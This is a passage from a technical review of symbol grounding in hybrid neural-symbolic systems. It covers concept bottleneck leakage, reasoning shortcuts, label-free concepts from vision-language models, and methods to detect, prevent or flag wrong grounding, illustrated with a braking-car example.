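Each test had only 50 puzzles, so a figure such as 52 per cent could be off by about 14 points either way, but the differences between the systems are too large for chance to explain. Shahid and Rothe conclude that grounding is necessary but not sufficient for handling new combinations, and that a system also needs separate training in reasoning.

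The results support the claim that grounding is not sufficient in systems of this type, since a network that reads digits well can still be bad at puzzles. But the comparison does not cleanly isolate grounding. Despite its name, the single-step "grounding-only" system also learned from completed puzzles, and it differs from its rival in design as well as in training. A more direct test would have paired the same perception module with an ordinary Sudoku program. Chang and colleagues point out that a program with the rules built in solves every puzzle, so correct symbols would have been sufficient in that test.

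The word "necessary" is doubtful for another reason. In the test with new digits, both systems gave almost every digit the wrong name, yet the system with many steps still solved 31 of 50 puzzles. (A puzzle presumably counted as solved if the grid satisfied the rules, since the numerals were unlikely to be right.) Shahid and Rothe attribute this success to the numerical descriptions that the perception module produces before it assigns a name. Pictures of 7s and pictures of 8s had clearly different descriptions, so the system could apply the rule against repeats without naming either digit correctly. An engineer could rely on such a system's output about whether two cells differ, but not about whether one of them contains a 7.

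The researchers also gave the system with many steps the correct symbols directly, so that it had nothing to perceive. It unexpectedly did worse than the system that had to read the pictures, solving about eight fewer puzzles out of 50 on average and scoring 0.45 rather than 0.76 for satisfying the rules. Shahid and Rothe suspect that practising on uncertain readings makes the learned reasoning more robust. They did not test that explanation separately, and a reasoner that does worse with perfect information may simply have learned its rules badly.

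## Do human labels or pretrained models give symbols their intended meaning?

A system trained only on answers often learns the wrong meanings for its symbols. To try to prevent this, developers can ask people to label every symbol in the training images with its true value, or they can take the symbols from a large model that has already learned to match words with pictures.

### Symbols that people have labelled

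The standard design built on human labels is the concept bottleneck model, which Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) studied in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. A first network predicts concepts that people have named in advance, such as "bone spur" or "black wing". A second stage computes the answer from those predictions alone. The first network corresponds to the braking car's perception module, and the concepts correspond to its symbols. The second stage, unlike the car's hand-written rule layer, is learned from data and is usually a small network or a weighted sum.

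Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the two parts. In independent training, the first network learns the symbols from human labels, and the second stage learns to get from those same labels to the answer. In sequential training, the second stage learns from the first network's predictions instead. In joint training, both parts learn at once by minimising

answer error + λ × symbol error,

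where a small λ makes the answer matter more than the symbols.

The bottleneck models were tested on two tasks. One was to grade arthritis from 0 to 3 in knee X-rays, using ten clinical features as symbols. The other was to identify 200 species of bird in photographs, using 112 attributes such as wing colour. On the X-rays, the bottleneck models did as well as a plain network or slightly better. On the birds, the plain network was wrong about 17.5 per cent of photographs, the joint bottleneck about 19.9 per cent, and the other two bottlenecks about 24 per cent. The bottlenecks got about 97 per cent of the individual bird attributes right, so good symbols came with little or no loss of accuracy in the answers.

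People can also correct the symbols by hand. If the model reports a bone spur that a radiologist recognizes as a flaw in the image, she can change that value, and the second stage recalculates the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing predicted values with human labels. Correcting two of the ten X-ray features reduced the typical error from over 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3.

Correction also tests whether the second stage uses a symbol as its name suggests. An X-ray model that Koh and colleagues trained jointly with λ = 0.01 failed this test, because its grades got slightly worse when they replaced the predicted values with the true ones. The second stage must have been relying on something in the predicted values that the true values did not contain.

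### What a score of 0.6 can carry

Suppose a developer has only one symbol, "red light", and trains a second stage to predict from it how hard the car should brake. The label is "gently" if the crossing is empty and "hard" if somebody is on it. Half of the images with a red light also show somebody crossing. The true value of "red light" is the same in every image with a red light, so it doesn't help the second stage choose between the two labels for those images.

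The perception module, however, outputs a number. Suppose that for a red light it gives 0.9 when the crossing is empty and 0.6 when somebody is on it. Both scores are above 0.5, so both count as "yes", and symbol accuracy is 100 per cent. The second stage can learn to brake hard whenever the score is below 0.75, and then every answer is right too. An engineer who reads "red light: 0.6, brake hard" will think the module was unsure about the light, when the 0.6 actually means somebody is on the crossing.

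This is leakage, meaning that a symbol's numerical value carries information to the next stage beyond the symbol's stated meaning. Joint training encourages leakage because it can lower the total loss. If the module outputs 0.9 for every image, the symbol loss is −ln 0.9 ≈ 0.11, and the second stage can only guess, which adds ln 2 ≈ 0.69. With λ = 1, the total is 0.80. With the code of 0.9 and 0.6, the average symbol loss rises to 0.31, but the answer loss can fall almost to zero. Scores of 0.90 and 0.89 would carry the same information with a lower symbol loss.

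A true correction can also do harm because of how the code uses the score. The engineer looks at the image, confirms that the light is red and sets the score to 1. Because the second stage now receives a number above 0.75, the car brakes only gently for the person on the crossing.

A hand-written rule layer is less vulnerable to leakage because it cannot learn to decode extra information in the concept scores. It treats a score of 0.6 as a probability, whatever the score encodes. Leakage matters most when the second stage is learned, as in nearly all concept bottleneck models.

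### How researchers found the leak

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, trained X-ray models with only one of the ten symbols and compared them with a model that received that symbol's true value. For the tenth symbol, the true value alone predicted the arthritis grade with a typical error of 0.80. The jointly trained model, which was supposed to use only its own estimate of that symbol, had an error of 0.44. With all ten symbols, the error was 0.42, so a single number contained almost everything the model had learned about the grade.

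Margeloiu and colleagues thought that independent training might avoid the problem, and their sequential models did come much closer to the true values, with an error of 0.75 for the tenth symbol. But *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) showed that symbols can leak even when the first network is trained without the final answers. That network was trained to report whether a handwritten digit was a 4 and whether it was a 5, using pictures that contained neither, so both correct values were always "no". A second network was then used to predict from the two scores whether the digit was odd or even. It was right 69 per cent of the time, when it should have been right only half the time if the scores had carried no other information.

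This is because a score depends on how closely a picture resembles a 4. A 9 usually looks more like a 4 than a 0 does, so the two may get different scores even though neither is a 4. Similarly, a pedestrian who partly hides a traffic light could lower the "red light" score even if nothing in training favours a code.

Leakage gets worse when the list of symbols leaves out something the answer depends on. Mahinpei and colleagues devised a task with three independent yes-or-no facts, in which the answer was "yes" if at least two were true. They labelled only two of the facts. Someone who knew only those two would have to guess in the half of cases where one was true and the other false. The jointly trained model had only these two symbols but still predicted the answer almost perfectly, because it had encoded the third fact in their scores.

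In 2022, Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez described how this could happen in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*. Cats and dogs both have fur and a tail, so those two symbols cannot distinguish them. But a network could score "fur" slightly higher than "tail" for cats and do the reverse for dogs, and the second stage would only have to compare the two scores to tell the animals apart.

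### Closing the leak

The obvious repair is to pass on only "yes" or "no" for each symbol. Havasi and colleagues did this and found two reasons why such models had performed worse. One was that the first network predicted each symbol separately, so it could give substantial probabilities to both "fur" and "scales", though no animal in the task had both. Havasi and colleagues had the network predict the symbols one after another, taking the earlier ones into account. The table gives their results for birds, and its middle column shows the share of photographs in which all 112 symbols were right.

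| What the second stage receives | All symbols right | Species right |
|---|---|---|
| Scores, joint training with λ = 0.01 | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Scores, joint training with λ = 0.1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Yes or no, each symbol predicted separately | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Yes or no, symbols predicted in sequence | 81.4% | 81.7% |

The first model identified the species about as well as the last model did, but it almost never got every attribute right. When the researchers corrected symbols by hand, the jointly trained models whose symbols were scores got worse, while the models with yes-or-no symbols improved.

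The other reason was an incomplete list of symbols, so Havasi and colleagues added unnamed yes-or-no symbols whose meanings the network learns in training. Developers can leave these out when they need an answer that depends only on the named symbols, or use them when accuracy matters more. Comparing the two results also shows how much the named symbols fail to cover. In the braking example, a difference would show that "red light" is not enough to decide how hard to brake.

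Symbols limited to yes-or-no values can still carry information beyond their intended meaning. Each can carry at most one bit, so a hundred can carry up to a hundred bits. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no symbols captured more about handwritten digits than one would expect.

More recent work has tried to measure leakage directly. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) uses information theory for this, and so does the definition that Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) gives in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*. A symbol leaks information about the answer if

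$$I(\hat{C};\, Y) > I(C;\, Y),$$

where C is the symbol's true value, Ĉ the value the network passes on, Y the answer, and I the mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. In the images with a red light, the true value gives 0 bits about how hard to brake and the score gives 1 bit. Espinosa Zarlenga distinguishes this from a symbol that carries extra information about another symbol. The "red light" score does both, because it also reveals whether there is a pedestrian.

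Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, used a more practical measure. They ranked the symbols by how closely they relate to the answer. Starting with the least related, they checked how much better a simple classifier could predict the answer from the network's values than from the true values. On their scale, 0 means no leakage and 1 is the maximum. Ordinary bottleneck models with human labels scored 0.10 on birds, 0.18 on computer-generated shapes and 0.41 on photographs of celebrities' faces. The problem researchers found in 2021 therefore remained in 2025, at least in models without special repairs.

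Espinosa Zarlenga argues that developers should not always want to eliminate leakage, where symbols carry information beyond their intended meaning. Real lists of symbols are nearly always incomplete. If nobody has labelled "scales", a model that can use only the labelled features will be bad at recognising reptiles. He calls leakage benign if it makes up for such gaps while the model still responds properly to corrections. To achieve this, he trains the model to answer well both when people supply all the symbol values and when it has to predict them.

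This is a good argument for leakage when users want accurate answers and the ability to correct the model. It is weaker when they want an explanation, because "red light: 0.6" is misleading even if a correction would work. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that with an incomplete list, even a model without leakage cannot fully explain its predictions. That claim seems too strong for a model that passes on only true yes-or-no values and has no other channel. Such a model will sometimes give worse answers, but they depend only on the symbols in the trace.

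### Accurate symbols that rest on the wrong evidence

A symbol can also be free of leakage and correct on nearly every test image while the network relies on the wrong part of the picture. The bird labels make this easy. The original annotations were noisy, so Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the attributes that most birds of that species had. If most crows in the data had black wings, they marked every crow as black-winged, including any whose wings were out of view.

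With labels like these, the species determines all 112 attributes. A network that recognised a crow by its beak could report black wings without using any visual information from the wings, and its symbol accuracy would be perfect. In the last row of the table from Havasi and colleagues, all the attributes were right in 81.4 per cent of photographs and the species in 81.7 per cent, as one would expect from such a network. The figures do not prove that the network worked this way, but symbol accuracy could not reveal it if it did.

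Researchers have looked for direct evidence of what the symbols track by using saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a network's output. Margeloiu and colleagues found that the symbol for wing pattern responded to the whole bird and the symbol for leg colour did not respond to the leg. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) reports that models could predict an attribute of a body part without seeing the part. Saliency maps are disputed, and Margeloiu and colleagues suspected that existing methods might be poorly suited to this kind of model. The maps therefore give reason to doubt that the symbols track what they are meant to, but they do not settle the question.

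Better labels seem to help. In *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024), models trained on chest X-rays used mostly the same parts of the image for every symbol when all patients in a class shared the same symbol labels. When each X-ray had its own labels, the models used different parts for different symbols, but several symbols still depended on areas outside the region where the finding was visible.

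Koh and colleagues ran a more direct test by changing the backgrounds of their bird photographs. For training, they cut out the birds and pasted each species onto one kind of scene, so that all robins might appear against the sky. They then shuffled the scenes for the test. The plain network's error rate in identifying species was 62.7 per cent, compared with between 48 and 50 per cent for the bottleneck models. The bottleneck models did better because many species share an attribute such as a black wing, so each attribute appeared against many backgrounds in training.

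The bottlenecks' symbols were wrong about 7 per cent of the time in this test, compared with about 3 per cent for the models trained and tested on ordinary photographs. The comparison is rough because the training images also differed, but it suggests that high symbol accuracy can depend partly on the scene. The accuracy of a "red light" symbol could similarly depend on junctions, crossings and queues of stationary cars, which accompany red lights in the training images and in any test images from the same roads. The engineer would discover this when the car met a red light without those surroundings, such as one at roadworks in open country.

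Labelled symbols also do not guarantee that a system will learn the right rule. Marconato and colleagues describe a task in which a model must decide whether the sum of two digits is odd. The training pairs are two even digits, two odd digits, or an odd digit followed by an even one. Even if the symbols are perfect, with 1 for odd and 0 for even, the model's second stage could learn to subtract the second symbol from the first. This gives the correct answers for the training pairs (0, 0 and 1), but it gives −1 instead of 1 for an even digit followed by an odd one.

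Marconato and colleagues use the term "joint reasoning shortcut" for right answers that come from wrong symbols, wrong learned rules or both. They report that symbol labels can make the symbols accurate even when the system doesn't learn the correct rule. The braking car avoids the problem of wrong learned rules because people wrote its rule.

### Symbols without human labels

Labelling 112 attributes in thousands of photographs is expensive, so many developers now use a vision-language model to do it. This is a network trained on a vast number of pictures with accompanying text. CLIP, which several of these systems use, turns a picture and a phrase into two lists of numbers and measures how closely the lists match. A developer can therefore measure how well "a bird with a black wing" fits a photograph without training anything.

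Label-free concept bottleneck models build on this. As Debole and colleagues describe the procedure, a language model first lists features that should help to identify each class. CLIP then scores every training image against each listed feature. A network learns to reproduce those scores, and the developer fits a weighted sum that computes the answer from them, with most weights at zero so that people can read it. Nobody labels the symbols. Some versions use CLIP's scores directly, and others use a detector called Grounding DINO to locate each feature in the image.

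Debole and colleagues tested how good these symbols are on three datasets that already had correct labels. They gave every system the same list of symbols, so the comparison tested how well the models detected features in the pictures, not which features a language model had proposed. First they compared the labels from three pretrained models with the datasets' own. Precision is the share of reported features that are present, and recall is the share of present features the model reports.

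| Images | CLIP | Grounding DINO | LLaVA-Phi3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 53 / 58 | 97 / 90 | 92 / 66 |
| Faces | 58 / 65 | 56 / 54 | 69 / 67 |
| Computer-generated shapes | 32 / 30 | 18 / 64 | 13 / 13 |

*(Precision / recall, in per cent, averaged over the symbols.)*

The low scores on shapes are surprising, since the symbols there are simple properties such as colour and form. Debole and colleagues suspect that the pretrained models had learned these properties well enough but had been trained on few images in this artificial style. If so, a model that supplies reliable symbols for daytime photographs could do poorly on infrared images.

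They then trained complete systems to identify the species for birds, predict the celebrity's gender for faces, and detect one particular red object for shapes.

| Images | Source of the symbols | Answer score | Symbol score | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes | dataset's own labels | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.18 |
| Shapes | CLIP, label-free | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.64 |
| Faces | dataset's own labels | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
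| Faces | CLIP, label-free | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| Faces | Grounding DINO | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.92 |
| Birds | dataset's own labels | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.10 |
| Birds | CLIP, label-free | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Birds | Grounding DINO | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.02 |

On every dataset, the label-free model came close to the answers of the model with proper labels or beat them, with far worse symbols.

The symbol score is the average area under the ROC curve, for which guessing normally gives 0.5. Averages of 0.25 are therefore hard to take at face value, and only the differences between rows are safe to use. Low leakage is not evidence of good symbols, because the measure counts only information beyond what the true values would provide, and in the bird data the true values already provide a great deal.

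The label-free models also did worse on bird species here than in their original publications, where they used up to ten thousand symbols. Debole and colleagues think a very long list of symbols may preserve information about the answer even if the individual symbols mean nothing, which would be another case of leakage.

### Programs that call a vision model

Instead of training a bottleneck, a developer can write an ordinary program that sends a vision model one question per symbol. For the braking car, the program would send "Is there a red light?" and "Is there a pedestrian?" and stop the car if either answer was yes. Anyone can read the program, and it leaves a trace of two questions, two answers and a rule.

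This design removes the ambiguity that comes from training on "stop" and "go" alone. A pretrained vision model was trained without the car's rule, on many captions in which pedestrians and red lights are different things. Marconato and colleagues expect pretraining to act partly like symbol supervision, since a model could hardly match so many pictures to their captions without separating basic properties such as colour and shape. The ambiguity returns if the developer then trains the vision model on "stop" and "go".

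The vision model can still be wrong about the picture. Marconato and colleagues urge caution because such models can fail to identify some basic visual concepts, hallucinate, and use the same concept inconsistently. As evidence of the first problem, they cite Debole and colleagues and Wüst and colleagues (2025), the latter of whom worked with visual puzzles.

Another problem arises when a language model both writes the program and supplies its symbols. According to Marconato and colleagues, Stein and colleagues (2025) found that such models invent poorly grounded symbols that still lead to accurate answers, a failure known as symbol hallucination. For instance, a model might choose "stop" based on the picture as a whole and then fill in "red light: true" to match. The resulting program would run correctly and read well, but its premise would be made up. Symbol hallucination resembles a reasoning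 shortcut, but it does not come from ambiguity in a fixed rule, so counting the maps that fit the rule cannot predict it.

It is unclear how far these findings apply to the strongest models of 2026. Debole and colleagues tested CLIP, Grounding DINO and a small version of LLaVA, and thought that larger models might label better but would need much more computing power. In August 2026, Marconato and colleagues supported their caution with studies from 2022 to 2025. A newer vision model may well recognise the coloured shapes that the older ones could not. The finding that a system can give good answers while using bad symbols depends less on how new the model is, because it follows from how the second stage learns.

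### The name, the accuracy and the readability

Human labels define what a symbol's name should mean. The people who commission them can write instructions, for example that "pedestrian" includes somebody in a wheelchair and excludes a passenger in a parked car. The module's output can then be judged against the labels, and anyone can learn the standard by reading the instructions. That standard is only as good as the labelling. Most of the X-ray features that Koh and colleagues used to correct their models came from a single radiologist, and the bird labels described a typical member of the species, which did not always match the bird in the picture.

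A pretrained model learns how to use a symbol's name from the way people write about pictures. This is much better than learning only from "stop" and "go", but nobody has written instructions for what the name covers. A caption is more likely to mention "a woman in a wheelchair" than "a pedestrian in a wheelchair", so a model's use of "pedestrian" may be narrower than the law's. Marra and colleagues note more generally that label-free models may inherit mismatches in meaning from pretrained models along with useful knowledge. An engineer can try different wordings of the question, but she needs pictures in which somebody has marked the pedestrians to find out which wording matches the law.

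Labels usually make symbols more accurate on images like the labelled ones, and they make that accuracy measurable. Debole and colleagues found that symbols from pretrained models ranged from excellent for birds to very poor for simple shapes, but they could tell only because each dataset came with labels. A developer who uses a label-free method because there are no labels can't make this check. Some human labelling therefore seems hard to avoid, though it need not cover everything. *Concepts Worth Having* (2026) proposes refining the symbols from a vision-language model with a minimal number of annotations.

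Neither human labels nor a pretrained model makes the perception module interpretable. Labels specify what the network should output, but its weights remain as hard to interpret as before. A pretrained model is usually a much larger network that someone else trained on data the engineer has never seen. If she has a well-labelled test set and the module passes on only "yes" or "no", she has good reason to believe a trace that contains "red light", but she can't tell from the trace whether the module responded to the lamp or to the queue of cars in front of it.

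## Can wrong grounding be detected or prevented?

Developers can check for wrong grounding before or after training. Before training, they can work out which wrong readings of the symbols the rules and data would leave uncorrected. This requires no labelled symbols, but it identifies only possible errors. After training, they can examine the symbols themselves, though they usually need labels to find the actual errors.

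### Checking the task before training

Bortolotti and colleagues wrote a program called countrss that counts the shortcuts a task permits. Checking the maps one by one is impractical beyond a few symbols, so the program represents each map as a grid of ones and zeros. For the car, the rows are the facts "red light", "no red light", "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian", and the columns are the module's reports of those facts. A 1 in the row "pedestrian" and the column "red light" means that the module reports pedestrians as red lights. The program writes a logical formula whose solutions are the grids that give the right answers on all the training data, and a solver counts them. For large tasks, the solver instead produces an estimate that is very likely to be close.

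The developer gives the program the rules and the combinations of symbol values that occur in her data. Bortolotti and colleagues tested it on rules about three bits. When the data included every combination, the program found 6 maps for the rule "all three are 1" and 24 for exclusive-or, which gives "yes" when an odd number of bits are 1. With a single training example, it found 192 maps for exclusive-or.

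The first two numbers are easy to check by hand. The order in which the module puts the three bits doesn't affect whether "all three are 1" is true, and three bits have six orders. Order doesn't affect exclusive-or either, and its value also stays the same if the module inverts two of the bits. The module can invert any of three pairs or none, which gives 6 × 4 = 24 readings. Both totals include the intended reading, so there are 5 actual shortcuts for "all three are 1" and 23 for exclusive-or.

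The grids leave out many shortcuts, because each reported symbol in them depends on a single fact. Only two grids fit the car's rule, the intended one and the one that swaps "red light" and "pedestrian", so with this encoding the program would find only one of the car's 26 shortcuts. It would miss, for example, a module whose "red light" is true for either a red light or a pedestrian, since that symbol depends on two facts. Marconato and colleagues explain that a version without this restriction would be far too large for current solvers. The program also relies on the same assumptions as the counting formula, such as that every image determines its true symbols. Among the rsbench tasks, only BDD-OIA, the one with photographs of real roads, doesn't meet these assumptions.

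Takemura and colleagues, in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, check only whether any wrong reading fits the rules. They give a solver the rules, exclude the intended reading, and have it search for another. The search took about half a second even for BDD-OIA, but no known method is fast for every set of rules.

If the solver finds no unintended reading that fits the labels, this proves that none exists, but only among readings that give every digit a different name. One of the tasks has four sums: 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. Only the intended one-to-one reading fits them. But a network could read both the 2 and the 4 as a 3, and the 3 as a 2, and still get every sum right, because 3 + 2 = 5 and 3 + 3 = 6. Another reading that fits turns 2, 3 and 4 into 4, 1 and 2, so that 1 and 3 share a name. The search finds both shortcuts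 when it runs without the one-to-one restriction, so a developer who wants a guarantee should run it that way.

For BDD-OIA, the search stopped at its limit of 10,000 shortcuts. Takemura and colleagues described the driving tasks with only two to eight invented examples. More data can only rule shortcuts out, so the full dataset may permit fewer.

### Checking the symbols after training

The developer can calculate symbol accuracy with a labelled test set, but a confusion table gives her more information. It lists, for each true value, how often the module output each possible value. If the module outputs "red light only" for every lone pedestrian, all the images in the row "pedestrian only" fall in the column "red light only". She can then see that the module consistently substitutes one value for another, which the average accuracy would hide.

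Bortolotti and colleagues also measure collapse, which is roughly the share of possible values that the module never reports:

$$\text{collapse} = 1 - \frac{\text{values the module reports}}{\text{possible values}}$$

In the car example, a module that uses "red light only" for all three stop situations reports two of the four combinations, so its collapse is 0.5. A module that swaps the two names uses all four combinations and has a collapse of zero, so the measure does not detect the swap. On a task with pairs of even digits and pairs of odd digits, DeepProbLog scored 0.94 for its sums but only 0.06 for its symbols. Its collapse was 0.61, with about half of the available digits in use.

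A developer with no symbol labels can train several systems until all of them answer well, then compare their symbols. If two systems assign different symbols to the same image, at least one must be wrong. Marconato and colleagues expect such differences when a task permits many shortcuts, because each network is likely to find a different one. Agreement is weaker evidence, since every network may have found the same easy shortcut.

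She can also change the rule and see whether the answers get worse. Bortolotti and colleagues did this with SDD-OIA, a set of computer-generated road scenes with the same symbols as BDD-OIA. When they replaced the ordinary traffic rules with those for an ambulance in an emergency, DeepProbLog's answer score fell from 0.80 to 0.62 and Logic Tensor Networks' from 0.82 to 0.72. She needs only the right answers under the new rule to run this test. But a plain neural network's score fell even further, from 0.93 to 0.47, so she cannot identify the cause from a drop alone. A shortcut that happens to suit the new rule would also pass the test.

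### Labels, rules and second tasks

Symbol supervision is the most direct remedy. Labelling the symbols in one of the car's three stop situations reduces the number of maps that fit from 27 to 9, labelling two leaves 3, and labelling all three leaves only the intended one. But nobody can label every combination of thirty symbols, and a flexible network can fit the labelled combinations while getting others wrong.

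Well-chosen labels rule out more wrong groundings. In an example from Takemura and colleagues, a network learns to read pictures of 0, 1, 2 and 3 from two sums, 0 + 3 = 3 and 1 + 2 = 3. Eight one-to-one readings of the pictures fit both sums. If a person confirms that the picture of a 0 means 0, two readings remain, and asking what the picture of a 1 means decides between them.

Shortcuts are harder to remove with real driving rules. Takemura and colleagues wrote a repair program that fixes the meaning of one symbol at a time until no shortcut is left. For BDD-OIA, it had to fix all 21 of the task's symbols. It failed on SDD-OIA even with 100 attempts, which is puzzling because fixing all 21 symbols there should leave no shortcut.

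Adding a true rule can exclude some wrong groundings without requiring more labels. For a car that must stop for pedestrians and red lights, Marconato and colleagues suggest adding the rule that a light cannot be red and green at once. If a pedestrian crosses at a green light, a module that reports the green light correctly can then no longer report a red one, so it has to report the pedestrian. But training on the stopping rule does not ensure that the module reports green lights correctly, because that rule does not use "green light". With three symbols and all six possible situations in the data, 5,184 maps from situations to symbols fit the stopping rule alone, and 1,024 still fit after the addition. Some tasks, such as ordinary addition, cannot be given another rule without changing what they mean.

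Joint training gives each example a second label, so that a shortcut must get two answers right. The choice of second label matters. In one example from the overview by Marconato and colleagues, a network reads pictures of digits one at a time and learns from two pairs, (4, 5) and (3, 2), with their sums and products as labels. Four readings fit these labels, although Marconato and colleagues write that only the intended one does. The network can swap 4 and 5 throughout, since 5 + 4 is still 9 and 5 × 4 is still 20, and it can swap 2 and 3 in the same way. It can make either swap, both or neither, so three of the four readings are shortcuts.

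Marconato and colleagues had just dismissed another second label, whether the first digit is greater than the second, because it also leaves shortcuts. That label contains exactly what the sum and product lack, which is the order of the digits:

| Labels for (4, 5) and (3, 2) | Readings that fit |
|---|---|
| Sum | 60 |
| Sum, and whether the first digit is greater | 15 |
| Sum and product | 4 |
| All three | 1 |

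The mistake does not affect the experiment in which sums and products together produced nearly perfect symbols, because the researchers measured those symbols directly. But it shows that even specialists can easily overlook a shortcut in a task with four digits, which is a good reason to let a solver do the checking.

### Prototypes, reconstruction and separate objects

Prototypes need far fewer labels than full symbol supervision. Marconato and colleagues describe the version by Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), from *Right for the Right Reasons*. A person labels a few example images for each symbol value. The network turns every image into a list of numbers, and the prototype for each value is the average of the lists for its labelled examples. A new image gets the value whose prototype is closest, and training penalises the network if it misclassifies the labelled examples. Andolfi and Giunchiglia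 proved that one labelled example per symbol value can reduce the number of shortcuts as much as full labelling does, provided that the images of each value form a separate cluster. Images of handwritten 3s readily form one, but dashcam images of pedestrians may not, because pedestrians come in many shapes and share the picture with other objects on the road.

In reconstruction, a second network redraws the image from the symbols. This rules out merged symbols but not one-to-one codes such as the swap. The second network requires extra resources, and for road scenes the developer would also need outlines of each object to separate a pedestrian from the background. Contrastive learning has a similar effect and requires fewer resources. It trains the module to give the same symbols to slightly altered copies of an image and different symbols to different images. The developer must choose the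 alterations carefully, since rotating a digit too far can turn it into another one.

Separate processing works well when the input comes in pieces, as pairs of digits do. For road scenes, the developer needs boxes around the objects, which people must draw or a detector must predict, and the detector can be wrong. Even perfect boxes only prevent the system from confusing one object with another. In rsbench's Kandinsky task, the system must find patterns in the shapes and colours of geometric figures, and a module can still confuse a figure's shape with its colour because both belong to the same figure.

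| Remedy | Main cost | What can survive | Result on BDD-OIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol supervision | labels for many combinations | errors in unlabelled combinations | some shortcuts remain |
| Added rules | an expert who finds a useful true rule | any reading the new rule permits | untested |
| Joint training | a second answer for every example | readings that get both answers right | untested |
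| Labelled prototypes | a few labelled examples per symbol value | errors where images form no clear clusters | some shortcuts remain |
| Reconstruction | a second network and slower training | swaps and other one-to-one codes | untested |
| Separate processing | a way to isolate each object | confusion within an object, upside-down codes | untested |

The last column comes from the overview, which covers ten remedies. Researchers had tried four of them on BDD-OIA: symbol supervision, prototypes, abductive learning, and a penalty that encourages the module to use all combinations of symbols. None of the four prevented every shortcut, but a remedy that removed nearly all shortcuts would get the same mark as one that removed none. Symbol labels did raise the symbol score in the 2023 driving experiment. The other six remedies have no results on these images, so it is unknown whether they work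 there.

### Systems that report their own doubt

A system whose symbols remain somewhat ambiguous after every practical remedy can still be useful if it assigns low confidence to those symbols. Marconato and colleagues report that ordinary hybrid systems tend to assign very high confidence even to wrong symbols. One cause is the common assumption that symbols are independent of one another given the image.

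The exclusive-or of two bits shows why. Suppose the pictures show a 1 and a 0, so the right answer is "yes". A module that reads each bit separately can learn the intended reading, (1, 0), or the upside-down one, (0, 1), and no training label can tell them apart. A system with the right amount of doubt would give each reading a probability of 0.5. Under independence, however, the module has only two numbers to set, the probability p that the first bit is 1 and the probability q that the second is. To be undecided between the two readings, it must set both to 0.5. The four combinations then get 0.25 each, including (0, 0) and (1, 1), which lead to the wrong answer. In general,

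$$P(\text{yes}) = p(1-q) + (1-p)q,$$

and this equals 1 only if p = 1 and q = 0, or p = 0 and q = 1. The system can therefore be sure of the answer only if it is also sure of one particular reading. Training rewards it for certainty about the answer, and so pushes it towards certainty about symbols that the data cannot settle. According to Marconato and colleagues, van Krieken and colleagues (2025) proved that independence prevents correct doubt for most rule layers.

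BEARS, a 2024 method by some of the same researchers, gets around this with an ensemble, a group of perception modules whose outputs it averages. Each member still treats symbols as independent, but an extra term in the training objective pushes the members to learn different shortcuts. Suppose a pedestrian crosses at a green light. One member reports only a red light and another reports only a pedestrian, each with full confidence. BEARS averages their probabilities for each combination of symbols, so "red light only" and "pedestrian only" each get 0.5. Both combinations lead to "stop", so that answer keeps a probability of 1. A single module that treated the symbols as independent could not give those two combinations 0.5 each. The members agree about symbols that the task does settle, so confidence in those stays high.

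The trace for this image lists a red light and a pedestrian as possible reasons the car stopped, each with a probability of 0.5, so the engineer learns that training has not determined which is correct. This is less informative than a correct trace, but much better than a confident false one. The ensemble's members don't need to cover every possible shortcut, because two that disagree about a symbol are enough to cast doubt on it. If they all make the same mistake, though, the ensemble will be confidently wrong.

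In experiments, BEARS made several kinds of hybrid system better at identifying which of their symbols were doubtful, and it outperformed other standard methods of estimating a network's uncertainty. Marconato and colleagues report that ensembles of 5 to 10 members were enough, although training that many modules still takes a lot of computation.

NeSyDM (van Krieken and colleagues, 2026) needs only one module. It uses a diffusion model, a network that builds its output in steps. All the symbols start out masked, with no value yet, and the model fills them in a few at a time, taking into account the values it has already chosen. For the exclusive-or, it might choose 1 or 0 for the first bit with equal probability and then give the second bit the opposite value. It would then produce (1, 0) and (0, 1) equally often, and never (0, 0) or (1, 1). Each step can still treat the symbols it fills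 in as independent, so the method can reuse the efficient calculations that rely on this assumption. In experiments, NeSyDM matched or beat BEARS both on how well its confidence fitted its accuracy and on symbol accuracy for unfamiliar kinds of data.

Neither method removes the shortcuts, but both help people decide which symbols to label. People can label the symbols the system is least certain about. In tests, choosing symbols this way with BEARS worked better than using an ordinary hybrid system's confidence, which is often a poor guide to whether its symbols are right.

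### Correcting a system through dialogue

A user may also notice a mistake that no automatic check would find, and hybrid systems give her a language for correcting it. Wagner and d'Avila Garcez (2021), in *Neural-Symbolic Integration for Interactive Learning and Conceptual Grounding*, demonstrated this on GoogLeNet, an image classifier that had no symbols for parts or patterns, so they created them afterwards. For "stripes", they collected 150 pictures with stripes and 150 without, and trained a simple classifier to distinguish the two sets using the activity in one of GoogLeNet's layers. They made a symbol for the horse family in the same way.

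A user could then query the network in logic, for example by asking whether everything horse-like and striped counted as a zebra. Over 3,000 images, that statement had a degree of truth of 0.98. Harnad proposed the same definition of "zebra" in 1990, but here it describes what a network had learned from pictures. The definition fails for the quagga, an extinct animal with a brown striped coat, which GoogLeNet classified as a zebra.

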